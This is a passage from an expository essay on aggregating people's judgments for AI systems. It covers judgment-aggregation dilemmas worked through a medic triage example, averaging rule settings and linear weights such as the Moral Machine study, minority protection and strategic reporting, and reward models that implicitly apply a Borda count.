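Medians can be inconsistent even for simple sums. Suppose one of three medics expects ten wounded soldiers and no wounded civilians, another expects ten wounded civilians and no wounded soldiers, and the third expects no wounded at all. The median estimate is zero for soldiers and zero for civilians, but ten for the total.

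A geometric average, which for three experts is the cube root of the product of their estimates, does preserve products. It gives a GDP of about 3,004 billion euros whether the panel averages the experts' GDP estimates or multiplies their averaged inputs. But it does not preserve sums, so it fails when the same panel also has to add figures.

Averaging can override a number that everyone agrees on. Suppose two planners estimate how many casualties will reach a field hospital. One expects two an hour for eight hours, and the other expects eight an hour for two hours, so both expect 16. Averaging their rates and durations separately gives five an hour for five hours, or 25 casualties. If the hospital has 20 beds, a machine that uses these averages will send patients elsewhere, although both planners think the hospital can cope.

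Dietrich and List's first theorem shows that a better kind of average will not solve the problem in general. No aggregation rule can meet all six of the theorem's conditions when three or more variables constrain one another, as happens when one is calculated from two others.

| Condition | What it requires | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every combination of consistent individual estimates | Met | Met |
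| Collective rationality | The pooled estimates are consistent with one another | Not met | Not met |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which estimates | Met | Met |
| Pairwise neutrality | When members split between two complete sets of estimates, the rule has no built-in preference for either set | Met | Met |
| Issuewise independence | The pooled figure for a variable depends only on the members' figures for that variable | Met | Met |
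| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a member switches to the pooled estimates, they stay the same | Met | Not met |

Averaging also breaks the last condition. Suppose one medic would accept a 10 percent risk to a helicopter crew and another would accept 20 percent, so the group's average is 15 percent. If the cautious medic then adopts the group's figure, the average rises to 17.5 percent, so the group's view changes because a member adopted it. This happens even where averages stay consistent, as they do with sums.

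Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to question. But they prove that if a rule accepts all consistent inputs and violates either condition, members can sometimes gain by misreporting their views.

### Ways out and their costs

The dilemma disappears in a kind of group that List and Pettit describe, whose members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the group has an odd number of members, the person in the middle is in the majority on every question. Majority voting then produces that person's own judgments, which are consistent and have at least one supporter. A team whose members differ only in overall caution might fit this description. The three medics cannot be lined up this way, because each is the only doubter on one condition and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

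Discussion may bring members closer to such an order but cannot guarantee one. If there is no such order, the group has to relax one of the other requirements. It could let a lead medic decide whenever the votes conflict, which gives up anonymity. The other main options are to decide by reasons, by verdicts, by an order of priority or by distance.

To decide by reasons, a group votes on each condition and derives the decision from the results. This always gives a consistent result, but in the medics' case it sends the casualty on a flight that all three oppose. With numbers, the group pools the basic variables and calculates the rest. The economists would multiply the median output per worker by the median number of workers and get a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, the lowest of their three estimates. If they treated GDP and the number of workers as basic instead, GDP would be 2,900 billion,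 and output per worker would be about 112 thousand euros instead of 106. The result depends on which questions count as reasons. The medics' rule specifies which ones do, but Dietrich and List point out that in a complex system such as an economy or the climate, there may be no clear line between reasons and conclusions.

If the medics vote on the decision itself, the casualty stays on the ground, as they all voted. But the team then forms no view on any of the conditions, and a refusal without reasons, like a log of past decisions, gives a machine little guidance for the next casualty.

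List proposes a more general method, an order of priority. The group votes on its questions in a fixed order, skipping any that its earlier answers have already settled. If the medics begin with the three conditions, they evacuate. If they begin with the verdict, they refuse, and then agree by majority that the casualty needs surgery and could survive the flight. Under their rule, they must then conclude that the landing site is unsafe, although two of the three think it is safe enough. If they had voted on the landing site before the casualty's fitness to fly, they would have had to record the casualty as unfit. Whoever sets the order chooses which majority to overrule. This choice can affect other casualties, because a machine that records the site as unsafe may refuse everyone else waiting there.

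A distance-based rule selects the consistent set of answers closest to the members' answers overall. One simple measure of distance is the number of disagreements, counting the verdict as a fourth question. Accepting all three conditions and evacuating differs from each medic's answers on two questions, for a total of six disagreements. Adopting Medic A's answers produces no disagreements with A and two each with B and C, for a total of four. B's and C's answers do equally well, and no other consistent set does better. The outcome under this rule is therefore to refuse the flight, but a tie-break is needed to decide which condition to reject.

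This rule meets every condition in Dietrich and List's theorem except issuewise independence, which it violates because a medic's answer on the landing site can affect the group's answer on surgery. The result also depends on how much weight each question gets. If the verdict gets less than a third of the weight of a condition, the closest set of answers is the one in favor of evacuating. So a designer who chooses a distance measure is still deciding how much reasons matter relative to verdicts.

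### When to follow the reasons and when the verdicts

The case for voting on reasons is strongest for bodies that have to explain their decisions. List notes that we expect people to give reasons for what they do and to be coherent across issues and over time, and that many political theorists expect the same of groups. A group without shared reasons will find it hard to treat like cases alike. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue citizens of the states in federal court. Three of the five justices in the majority gave one reason and two gave another, but a majority of the Court rejected each reason. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* recounts that some later courts followed the outcome and others followed the votes on the reasons.

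The case for voting on verdicts is that people can agree on an act without agreeing on why. List suggests that a legislature may unanimously want to protect a habitat while its members disagree over whether to do so for its beauty, its species or its religious importance. If the legislature had to adopt an official reason, it might offend people who support the policy, or fail to adopt it. In *Burnham v. Superior Court* (1990), all nine justices agreed that California's courts could hear a suit against a visitor who had received the legal papers while he was there, but no single reason won five votes. Requiring a majority for the reasons could have overturned a result that no justice opposed. In practice, even in dilemma cases, lawyers treat the result that most justices voted for as the Supreme Court's judgment, though *Fulminante* shows that a justice can change his own vote to follow the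 majority's view on the reasons.

List thinks the right procedure varies from case to case. He gives two more examples with the same pattern of votes as the habitat example, but would use a different procedure in each. In the first, each of three judges thinks a defendant committed a different crime. All three would send him to prison, but two out of three reject each charge. List would follow the votes on the reasons and let the defendant go, because a court must be able to say what someone is in prison for. In the second, each of three judges finds a different flaw in a trial. List would follow the votes on the decision and order a retrial, because the greater danger is that a flawed conviction will stand.

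When the questions are factual, the better way to vote also depends on what the members are good at judging. Suppose the members of a tenure committee are each right 65 percent of the time about a candidate's teaching, and equally often about her research. Only about 42 percent of them will judge an excellent candidate to be excellent at both. A large committee that votes directly on tenure will almost always turn her down, while one that votes on teaching and research separately will almost always get it right. In List's example of a space shuttle, voting on each part separately gives the worse result. Each engineer can probably tell whether something is wrong but is unlikely to identify the faulty part. If they vote part by part, every part passes and they approve an unsafe shuttle for launch.

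The three medics have good reason to trust their verdicts even if they judge each condition fairly well. Assume that each medic is right 70 percent of the time on each condition, that their errors are independent, and that each condition was as likely to hold as not before they voted. A two-to-one vote that a condition holds then makes it 70 percent likely to hold. The chance that all three hold is $0.7^3$, or about 34 percent. Voting on reasons treats each 70 percent probability as a certainty, so it approves a flight that probably fails at least one condition. If 300 medics split two to one on each condition, the majorities would almost certainly be right, and voting on reasons would be much safer. A small panel should be wary of voting on reasons when the votes are close.

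The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. If most medics favour a flight outright, most must also accept each condition, but the reverse is not true. Voting on conditions therefore approves every flight that voting on verdicts would, and some others. It will leave behind fewer people who should have gone, but fly more people who should have stayed. Which error is worse depends on the wound and the danger to the crew.

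Members may also vote dishonestly when they vote on reasons. Each condition in the medics' case passed by one vote, so any medic could stop the flight by rejecting a condition that she actually accepts. List reports, from joint work with Dietrich, that the two procedures always give the same decision if people care mainly about the final decision and all vote in the way most likely to get the one they want. Dishonest voting is less of a danger when medics answer general questions long before a case arises, because they do not yet know which answers would lead to the decision they want.

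### Whether the group has a mind of its own

Pettit concludes from the dilemma that a group which keeps its judgments consistent will sometimes hold a view that most or all of its members reject. Pettit and List argue that such a group can be an agent in its own right, itself responsible for what it does. Individualists such as the philosopher Kirk Ludwig reply that the only agents involved are the members, who have agreed to abide by a procedure.

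*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests this empirically. It examines 14 Supreme Court cases in which a majority accepted some reason for the decision but split over the grounds for that reason. The argument is that if later judges regarded the Court as a single rational agent, they should give the grounds in the lead opinion as much authority as the reason that rests on them. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified later citations as positive, negative or neutral. The reason with majority support was cited more favourably than the lead opinion's grounds in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two. It was also cited more favourably than the rival grounds in 11 cases. The differences were small, though, and it was cited more favourably than both sets of grounds in only seven cases.

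This is weak evidence against group agency. American judges learn to count votes when they read a precedent, so they would probably discount a minority's grounds regardless of their views on group minds. The Supreme Court also votes on verdicts, while Pettit's argument is most plausible for groups that let their reasons govern their decisions.

The dispute over whether the team is an agent matters to the medics mainly when something goes wrong. If the helicopter takes off and the casualty dies, each medic can truthfully say that she was against the flight. Those who think the team is an agent can hold it responsible, while those who don't must blame the medics for accepting the procedure or the designer for choosing it.

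## Averaging the settings of decision rules

A designer can avoid votes by averaging numbers. Suppose each medic's policy is a rule with adjustable settings, such as the lowest chance of survival at which she will operate. The designer averages each setting across the medics and gives the machine the rule with those averaged settings. This always produces one usable rule, but whether it respects what the medics agree on depends on how the rule uses its settings.

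### When averaged thresholds overrule everyone

Suppose two medics score each casualty from 0 to 1 on need for treatment and on chance of survival. Each medic treats a casualty only if both scores reach her minimums.

| | Minimum need | Minimum survival chance | Casualty who scores 0.6 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 0.2 | 0.8 | Refuse (survival too low) |
| Medic B | 0.8 | 0.2 | Refuse (need too low) |
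| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | Treat |

Medic A will treat almost anyone who is likely to live, and Medic B will treat almost anyone who is badly hurt. Both would refuse this casualty, but a machine that uses the average of their minimums would treat him, which violates unanimity.

Such casualties can be common. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each medic treats 16 percent of casualties and the machine treats 25 percent. More than a third of the machine's patients, or 9 percent of all casualties, are people both medics would refuse. The average of two equally strict medics is thus more lenient than either, and a hospital that stocked supplies to treat 16 percent of casualties would run short.

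As in the helicopter case, the medics refuse for different reasons. But majority votes on the conditions can overrule everyone only if there are at least three conditions, while averaging can do it with two. This is because a vote records only that Medic A accepts the casualty's need, while an average also includes how low her minimum for need is, which offsets much of Medic B's high one.

Averaging gives even worse results for some rules. Suppose each medic gives priority to casualties within a band of severity on a scale from 0 to 10. One medic chooses 1 to 3, to get soldiers back on duty quickly, and the other chooses 7 to 9, to save those in most danger. The averaged band runs from 4 to 6, so the machine gives priority only to casualties whom both medics would make wait.

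### The convexity condition

A simple test shows which unanimous decisions stay the same after the experts' settings are averaged. Let $S$ be the set of all settings that lead to a particular decision in a particular case. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of a disc but not a crescent.

Averaging preserves a unanimous decision, for every group and every way of weighting its members, exactly when $S$ is convex. If all the members would make the decision, all their settings lie in $S$. When $S$ is convex, the average of those settings also lies in $S$, so the averaged rule makes the same decision. If $S$ is not convex, some point between two settings in $S$ lies outside it. If two medics have those settings and are weighted so that their average is that point, the averaged rule does not make the decision they would both make.

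A casualty who scores 0.6 on both scales is treated under any pair of minimums in which neither number exceeds 0.6. These pairs fill a square, which is convex. If every medic would treat him, all their minimums for need and survival are at most 0.6, so the average for each is too.

All other pairs, those with at least one minimum above 0.6, lead to refusal. They form an L-shape around the square. Medic A's settings are in one arm of the L and Medic B's are in the other, so the line between them passes through the square. Any average that gives Medic A between one third and two thirds of the weight falls inside the square and leads to treatment.

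The result reverses if a medic treats whenever either score is high enough. Averaging then preserves unanimous refusals but may not preserve unanimous decisions to treat. If the rule has only a single minimum score, averaging preserves both, because when every medic's minimum is at or below the patient's score, the average minimum is too, and when every minimum is above it, so is the average.

Two minimums are also safe if the medics differ only in overall strictness. Suppose one medic has the lowest minimum on both scales. The averages are then at least as high as her minimums, so the machine refuses everyone she refuses. List and Pettit's condition for consistent majorities was similar. It required that the members could be lined up in a single order that ran from one side to the other on every question.

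Adams and colleagues' method of picking the option nearest to a target also passes the test. The targets nearer to one option than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a convex set. If every medic's target is nearest to the same option, their average target is too. But when the medics' targets are very different, the average may be nearest to a middling option that none of them would have picked first.

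### Averaging linear weights

Many decision rules use weights instead of minimums. A linear rule multiplies each attribute of an option by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and picks the option with the highest score. With weights $w=(w_1,w_2)$, an option $a=(a_1,a_2)$ scores $w\cdot a=w_1a_1+w_2a_2$.

Averaging the weights of linear rules keeps every unanimous preference between two options. Suppose each of $n$ medics scores $a$ above $b$, so that $w_i\cdot a-w_i\cdot b>0$ for every medic $i$. With the averaged weights $\bar w$,

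$$\bar w\cdot a-\bar w\cdot b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i\cdot a-w_i\cdot b\right)>0,$$

because an average of positive numbers is positive.

The averaged rule also scores all options on a single scale, so it cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A, as majority votes sometimes do. The guarantee extends to decisions about one casualty at a time. If each medic treats a casualty whenever a weighted score reaches her cut-off, averaging both the weights and the cut-offs preserves every unanimous decision to treat or not to treat.

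This guarantee depends on averaging weights that describe each person separately. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that a linear score obtained in another way may not respect unanimity. For example, a score produced by fitting one model to everyone's pooled comparisons may not.

An averaged linear rule can still pick an option that is nobody's first choice. Suppose the attributes are the benefits to two patients, and Medic A counts only the first patient's benefit while Medic B counts only the second's.

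| Option | Medic A, weights (1, 0) | Medic B, weights (0, 1) | Average, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The machine picks the last option, which both medics rank second. This compromise doesn't violate unanimity, because there is no option that both medics prefer to it. The averaged rule also doesn't favor sharing for its own sake. If sharing scarce blood would save neither patient, that option scores (0, 0), and the machine gives all the blood to one of them.

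### The size of the weights

If Medic A's weights are (10, 0) instead of (1, 0), all her scores are ten times higher but her choices stay the same. The average with Medic B's weights, however, is now (5, 0.5). The three options score 5, 0.5 and 3.3, so the machine picks Medic A's favourite. Neither medic has changed, and no one could tell from a record of their choices which set of weights was the right one for Medic A.

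The usual remedy is to put everyone's weights on a common scale before averaging, but there are several ways to do this. Suppose one medic cares only about years of life gained, and another cares equally about a year of life and a point on a quality-of-life scale. If each medic's weights must add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.75, 0.25), so a year is worth three points. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1 instead, the second medic's weights are about (0.71, 0.71), and in the average a year is worth about 2.4 points.

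The averaged policy also depends on the units. If the designer measures life in decades and again makes the weights add up to 1, the second medic's weights become about (0.91, 0.09). Under the new average, a decade is worth 21 points, or 2.1 points a year. A machine choosing between one more year for one patient and 2.5 more points for another could therefore decide either way, depending on whether the designer measured life in years or decades.

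Economists have long known about this gap. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group whose choices under risk are rational and respect unanimity must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which are numbers for how much each member values each outcome. But as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, the theorem does not identify the weights, so a group needs further principles to choose them. One such principle is to give everyone's weights the same total. This is a decision to give everyone an equal say, which is reasonable for a panel of equally qualified medics but does not follow from their choices.

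### The Moral Machine average

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to average people's moral weights. It used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a driverless car with failed brakes should sacrifice. It described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of victims of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. It fitted a linear rule to each person's answers and took the plain mean of the 1.3 million sets of weights. In an emergency, the car would choose the outcome with the highest average score.

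The team averaged the models partly for speed, since a car cannot poll a million models in a split second. To test the averaged rule, they compared its choices with the results of a Borda count among the individual models. In a Borda count, an option gets more points the higher a voter ranks it. The averaged rule picked the vote's winner in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent of cases with ten.

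The test shows that averaging was a good substitute for that vote, but it doesn't show that the individual models were right. People had given about 14 answers each, which the team acknowledged may be too few. In a simulation, models fitted to 30 answers per person led to the correct group decision 84 percent of the time.

A plain mean of the weights also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so a person whose answers fit a clear pattern gets large weights and an erratic person gets small ones. With 14 answers and 23 features, some set of weights will often predict every one of a person's answers. Multiplying those weights by ten improves the fit further, so the data alone put no limit on that person's influence.

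Averaging also raises a concern about minorities. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2 percent also means that the averaged rule almost always sided with the majority. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses this concern with a model of two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same weights and the minority's share of the population is $\alpha$.

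One can draw each group's weights as an arrow from the origin. Only the arrow's direction affects the group's choices, so Feffer and colleagues give all arrows the same length. They also assume that the difference between two random options is equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups then agree on a share of cases that depends only on the angle $\theta$ between their arrows, measured in radians:

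$$\rho=\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi}$$

Each group has a line at right angles to its arrow, and it prefers the first option if the difference between the options points to the arrow's side of that line. The two groups' lines cross at the angle $\theta$, and the groups disagree only when the difference falls into one of the two wedges of angle $\theta$ between the lines. Together these wedges take up $2\theta$ of the full circle of $2\pi$, so the groups agree on every case at 0 degrees, on half of cases at 90 degrees and on none at 180 degrees.

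The average of the two arrows lies between them, at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}.$$

The minority wins a share $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30 percent at 90 degrees, $\tan\varphi=0.3/0.7$, so $\varphi$ is about 23.2 degrees and the minority wins $23.2/90$, or about 26 percent, of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees, $\varphi$ is about 18.8 degrees and the share falls to $18.8/150$, or about 12.5 percent.

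| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes that the minority wins | All cases decided as the minority would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 88% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. At 180 degrees, its arrow points directly opposite the majority's, so it shortens the average without changing its direction. Length has no effect on choices, so the machine chooses as if the minority did not exist.

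The minority still wins more disputes under averaging than it would if the two groups voted on each case, since the majority would then win them all. The worst results also occur only when the groups disagree about whether a feature counts for or against an option. If everyone agrees that more need and better odds are both reasons to treat, no weight is negative and the angle cannot exceed 90 degrees. In the model, a 30 percent minority then wins at least 26 percent of disputes. Medics could be further apart on an attribute such as affiliation focus if some favour their own unit and others overcorrect to avoid favouring it.

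### Exaggerated reports

Feffer and colleagues' other finding is harder to dismiss. When each group can report false weights to pull the average toward its true ones, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true weights, whatever the minority reports.

Suppose the majority of 70 percent cares only about the first attribute, with weights (1, 0), and the minority cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The majority can report about (0.90, −0.43), as if it thought the second attribute a bad thing. The average is then

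$$0.7\times(0.90,\,-0.43)+0.3\times(0,\,1)\approx(0.63,\,0),$$

which leads to the same choices as (1, 0). The minority cannot improve on its honest report, and it loses every dispute.

The same thing happens whenever the reports settle into a pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither group could do better by changing only its own report. For a 30 percent minority, such an equilibrium exists if the angle is less than about 155 degrees. At larger angles, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's.

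Questioning medics long before a case arises helps against dishonest votes on reasons, but it does little to protect an average of weights, because an exaggerated weight shifts the machine's choices in the same direction in every future case. A medic who knows even roughly where her colleagues stand could answer each probe as a more extreme version of herself would. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group need not even coordinate to do this.

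They also consider two other methods. Drawing one person's weights at random would let the minority win its proportional share of disputes, while taking the median of each weight would let the majority win all of them.

### An average of directions

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, start from the same criticism and prove that in the worst case the ordinary mean gives a minority no agreement. They still average, but they replace the ordinary mean with the angular mean, which is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows.

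With two groups, this means choosing $\varphi$ to minimize $(1-\alpha)\varphi^2+\alpha(\theta-\varphi)^2$. The minimum is at $\varphi=\alpha\theta$, so a 30 percent minority wins 30 percent of disputes for any $\theta$. When $\theta$ is 150 degrees, the angular mean is 45 degrees from the majority's arrow, while the ordinary mean is less than 19 degrees from it.

Baharav and colleagues prove a guarantee for any number of groups, again assuming that options vary equally in all directions. In the long run, the machine's rankings agree with each group on at least that group's share of all pairs of options. This is weaker than guaranteeing each group a proportional share of disputes, because it also counts the pairs on which nobody disagrees. The ordinary mean meets this standard for the 30 percent minority at 120 degrees but not at 150.

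The angular mean also preserves unanimous preferences. If all the arrows rank $a$ above $b$, they lie on one side of a flat boundary. Reflecting a direction from the other side across the boundary would bring it closer to every arrow, so the angular mean cannot lie on that other side. The method also ignores the arrows' lengths, but changing an attribute's units still changes the angles.

How much difference this makes in practice depends on how much people disagree. Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three sets of real preferences, including the Moral Machine data. The participants' weights were similar enough that every rule gave everyone a proportional share. The angular mean did much better than the ordinary one only after the researchers selected participants to increase disagreement. This is reassuring about averaging the general public's weights, but less so about averaging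 those of experts whom a designer has picked to represent rival schools of triage.

Another option is to keep the groups' models separate and combine their choices by voting. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) did this in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, using one model for each country in the Moral Machine data. They found that proportional voting rules treated the countries more equally than a single global model did.

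### The case for averaging

Averaging is easy to carry out and explain, and anyone can inspect the resulting weights. Every member also influences the result. If one medic starts to care a little more about survival, the average moves a little, whereas a majority vote would usually stay the same. If the members' rules are linear, averaging keeps whatever they all agree on.

Designers still use averaging for serious decisions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 members of academic communities to compare possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts. The results differed on six measures, such as years of life gained per heart and survival on the waiting list. From about 40 comparisons per person, the team derived each person's weights for the six measures,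 scaled to add up to 1, and then averaged the weights across people. Years of life gained had the highest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28.

Zilberstein and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that it maximizes the participants' total welfare. This follows because an option's average score is its total score divided by the number of people. But the total depends on the decision to scale everyone's weights to the same sum.

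The team then trained an allocation policy to serve the averaged weights. In a simulation with real patient records from 2019, it achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current American policy. These figures measure how well each policy serves the average, not how many of the 26 people would accept it. On one measure, the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons, the average weight was 0.10 and the standard deviation was 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, this spread means that a few people cared about it a great deal and most cared very little.

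### Whether people's moral rules are linear

The guarantee about unanimity applies to people only to the extent that linear rules describe how they decide. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports how 20 members of the American public explained their choices between patients who need a kidney. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis became serious. Several let one feature change the importance of another, as when dependents mattered only if they were young.

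Other participants gave each patient points and added them up, which is close to a weighted sum. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said weighing the features fitted them best, although they could not give exact weights. So the interviews show that strictly linear rules are wrong for many people, though such rules could still be good approximations.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, measured how good the approximation is. They fitted models to each person's kidney decisions in two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, and tested them on decisions left out of the fitting. Linear models were right 90 percent of the time in the first study and 89 percent in the second. Models that could also represent thresholds and interactions were right 90 percent of the time in both. The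 gap was wider for simulated people who followed explicit rules with thresholds, where linear models were right 85 percent of the time and the more flexible models 89 percent.

Zilberstein and colleagues found something similar for hearts. Their linear models predicted 76 percent of new answers, or 80 percent when answers that the options were too close to call were excluded. For the 13 people who had explained their choices in writing, the linear models predicted 82 percent, while language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79 percent. Linear weights may suit this task particularly well because participants compared statistics for a whole country, which have fewer natural thresholds than a single patient's prospects.

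A linear model can therefore predict a person's decisions well while misdescribing how she makes them. One of Cousins and colleagues' participants treated having one dependent as very different from having none, but saw little difference between one and two. A linear model of this person was only two percentage points less accurate than the fuller model, but it did not capture the jump between none and one.

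Designers can sometimes remove the problem by choosing different features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explains that a linear rule has to be linear only in the features the designer chooses, not in the raw attributes. A feature that equals 1 for patients with any dependents and 0 for the rest turns that participant's threshold into an ordinary weight. This is harder when everyone has a different threshold, because the rule then needs a feature for each one, and fitting them all takes many more answers.

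A rough linear approximation may even be safer to average than an accurate description. Medic A requires at least 0.2 for need and 0.8 for survival. A linear rule that treats everyone with a survival score of at least 0.8 agrees with her on 96 percent of casualties if the scores are evenly spread. A similar rule based on need alone agrees equally often with Medic B. Averaging these two rules gives a rule that treats a casualty if the mean of the two scores is at least 0.8. It refuses the casualty who scores 0.6 on both, and it never goes against a decision that the two medics share.

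However, this machine treats only 8 percent of casualties, half as many as either medic. If the designer lowers the cut-off to about 0.72 so that the machine treats 16 percent, it again treats some people whom both medics would refuse. These people make up about 1.4 percent of all casualties, instead of 9 percent.

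## Training one reward model on everyone's choices

Averaging weights requires a separate rule for each person, and fitting each rule takes dozens of that person's answers. Developers of language models usually don't fit separate rules. They collect comparisons from many people, some of whom supply only a few, and train a single reward model on all the comparisons. A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's possible outputs. The developers then adjust the system to produce higher-scoring outputs, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A designer of a triage machine could do the same with a log of many medics' choices.

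### From comparisons to scores

Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss that adds up one term for each recorded comparison:

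$$\mathcal L=\sum\log\left(1+e^{-(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected}))}\right)$$

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Suppose seven medics out of ten would evacuate a casualty. The loss is lowest when the reward for evacuation is higher by $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, because that gap predicts evacuation 70 percent of the time. A single medic who chose evacuation seven times out of ten on the same question would produce the same gap, and her other three answers could reasonably be treated as slips. But when ten medics firmly disagree, the same calculation treats the judgments of three of them as noise. This is why *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes reward modelling among people who disagree as a form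 of preference aggregation, in which developers are in effect holding a vote even if they never chose a voting rule.

The data may not show whether people disagree. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split can come from people who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of views, under mild assumptions about how people choose.

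### The hidden rule is a Borda count

In the simplest case, the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others, and people have compared every pair equally often. The fitted scores then rank the responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against each other response, averaged over those responses.

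The proof is short. At the lowest loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative for response $y$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}=\text{Borda}(y),$$

where the sum runs over all $m$ responses and a response counts as tied with itself. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$, so predicted and actual win rates must match. The predicted rate depends only on $r(y)$ and rises with it, which means that a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo published this identity in 1929, in work on ranking the players in a tournament.

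A Borda count favours responses that do fairly well against all the alternatives. Suppose five medics rank three treatments. Three put operating first, stabilizing the patient second and giving only pain relief last. The other two put stabilizing first, pain relief second and operating last.

| | Wins against operating | Wins against stabilizing | Wins against pain relief | Average | Fitted score |
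|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Stabilize | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Pain relief | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Stabilizing gets the highest score even though three out of five medics would operate. No medic ranks it last, so it may well be the better compromise. Critics of the Borda count say it favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject.

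The result also depends on which alternatives are in the data. If the medics had never considered pain relief, operating would have won. It would also win if the developers added three more wordings of the advice to stabilize and the medics had no preference among the wordings. Each wording would then win only 58 percent of its comparisons on average, against 60 percent for operating. This is a realistic problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours.

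Later training can turn a small lead into near-certainty. The standard method multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales, where $\beta$ sets how hard the developers push towards high scores. If $\beta$ is 10 and the system starts out equally likely to recommend operating or stabilizing, it ends up recommending stabilizing about 21 times as often as operating, even though the panel was split.

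Developers can choose a different rule by changing the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, construct losses that imitate the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an option wins, and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Some developers unintentionally apply something close to the Copeland rule by replacing each split vote with its majority answer before training.

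### When the majorities form a cycle

No single score can reproduce every pattern of majority preferences. Suppose one medic ranks three treatments A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a majority cycle, in which two of the three medics prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

To match the two-thirds majorities, A's score must exceed B's by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and B's must exceed C's by the same amount. A's score is then 1.39 above C's, but the third majority requires C's to be 0.69 above A's. No set of scores fits all three majorities, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows with the same numbers. Differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, and here they would have to add up to $3\ln 2$. The best fit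 gives all three treatments the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one. A few extra comparisons would be enough to put any of the three on top.

If a cruder model's features do not distinguish A from C, it has to score them equally. This hides the contradiction in the cycle, but it also ignores a real preference between the two. Dong and colleagues show that the avoidable part of the loss splits exactly into the information that the features discard and the contradictions that they expose. In their experiments with jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, this avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so describing the options in more detail does not always improve the pooled score.

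Another approach is to assign probabilities to the options instead of choosing a single winner. A maximal lottery does this so that, when an option drawn from it is compared with one drawn from any other lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second. For the three medics in the cycle, it gives each treatment a probability of one third. But the probabilities don't generally match the distribution of opinion. If one option beats every other option by majority, the lottery always picks it, so in the example with five medics it would always choose to operate.

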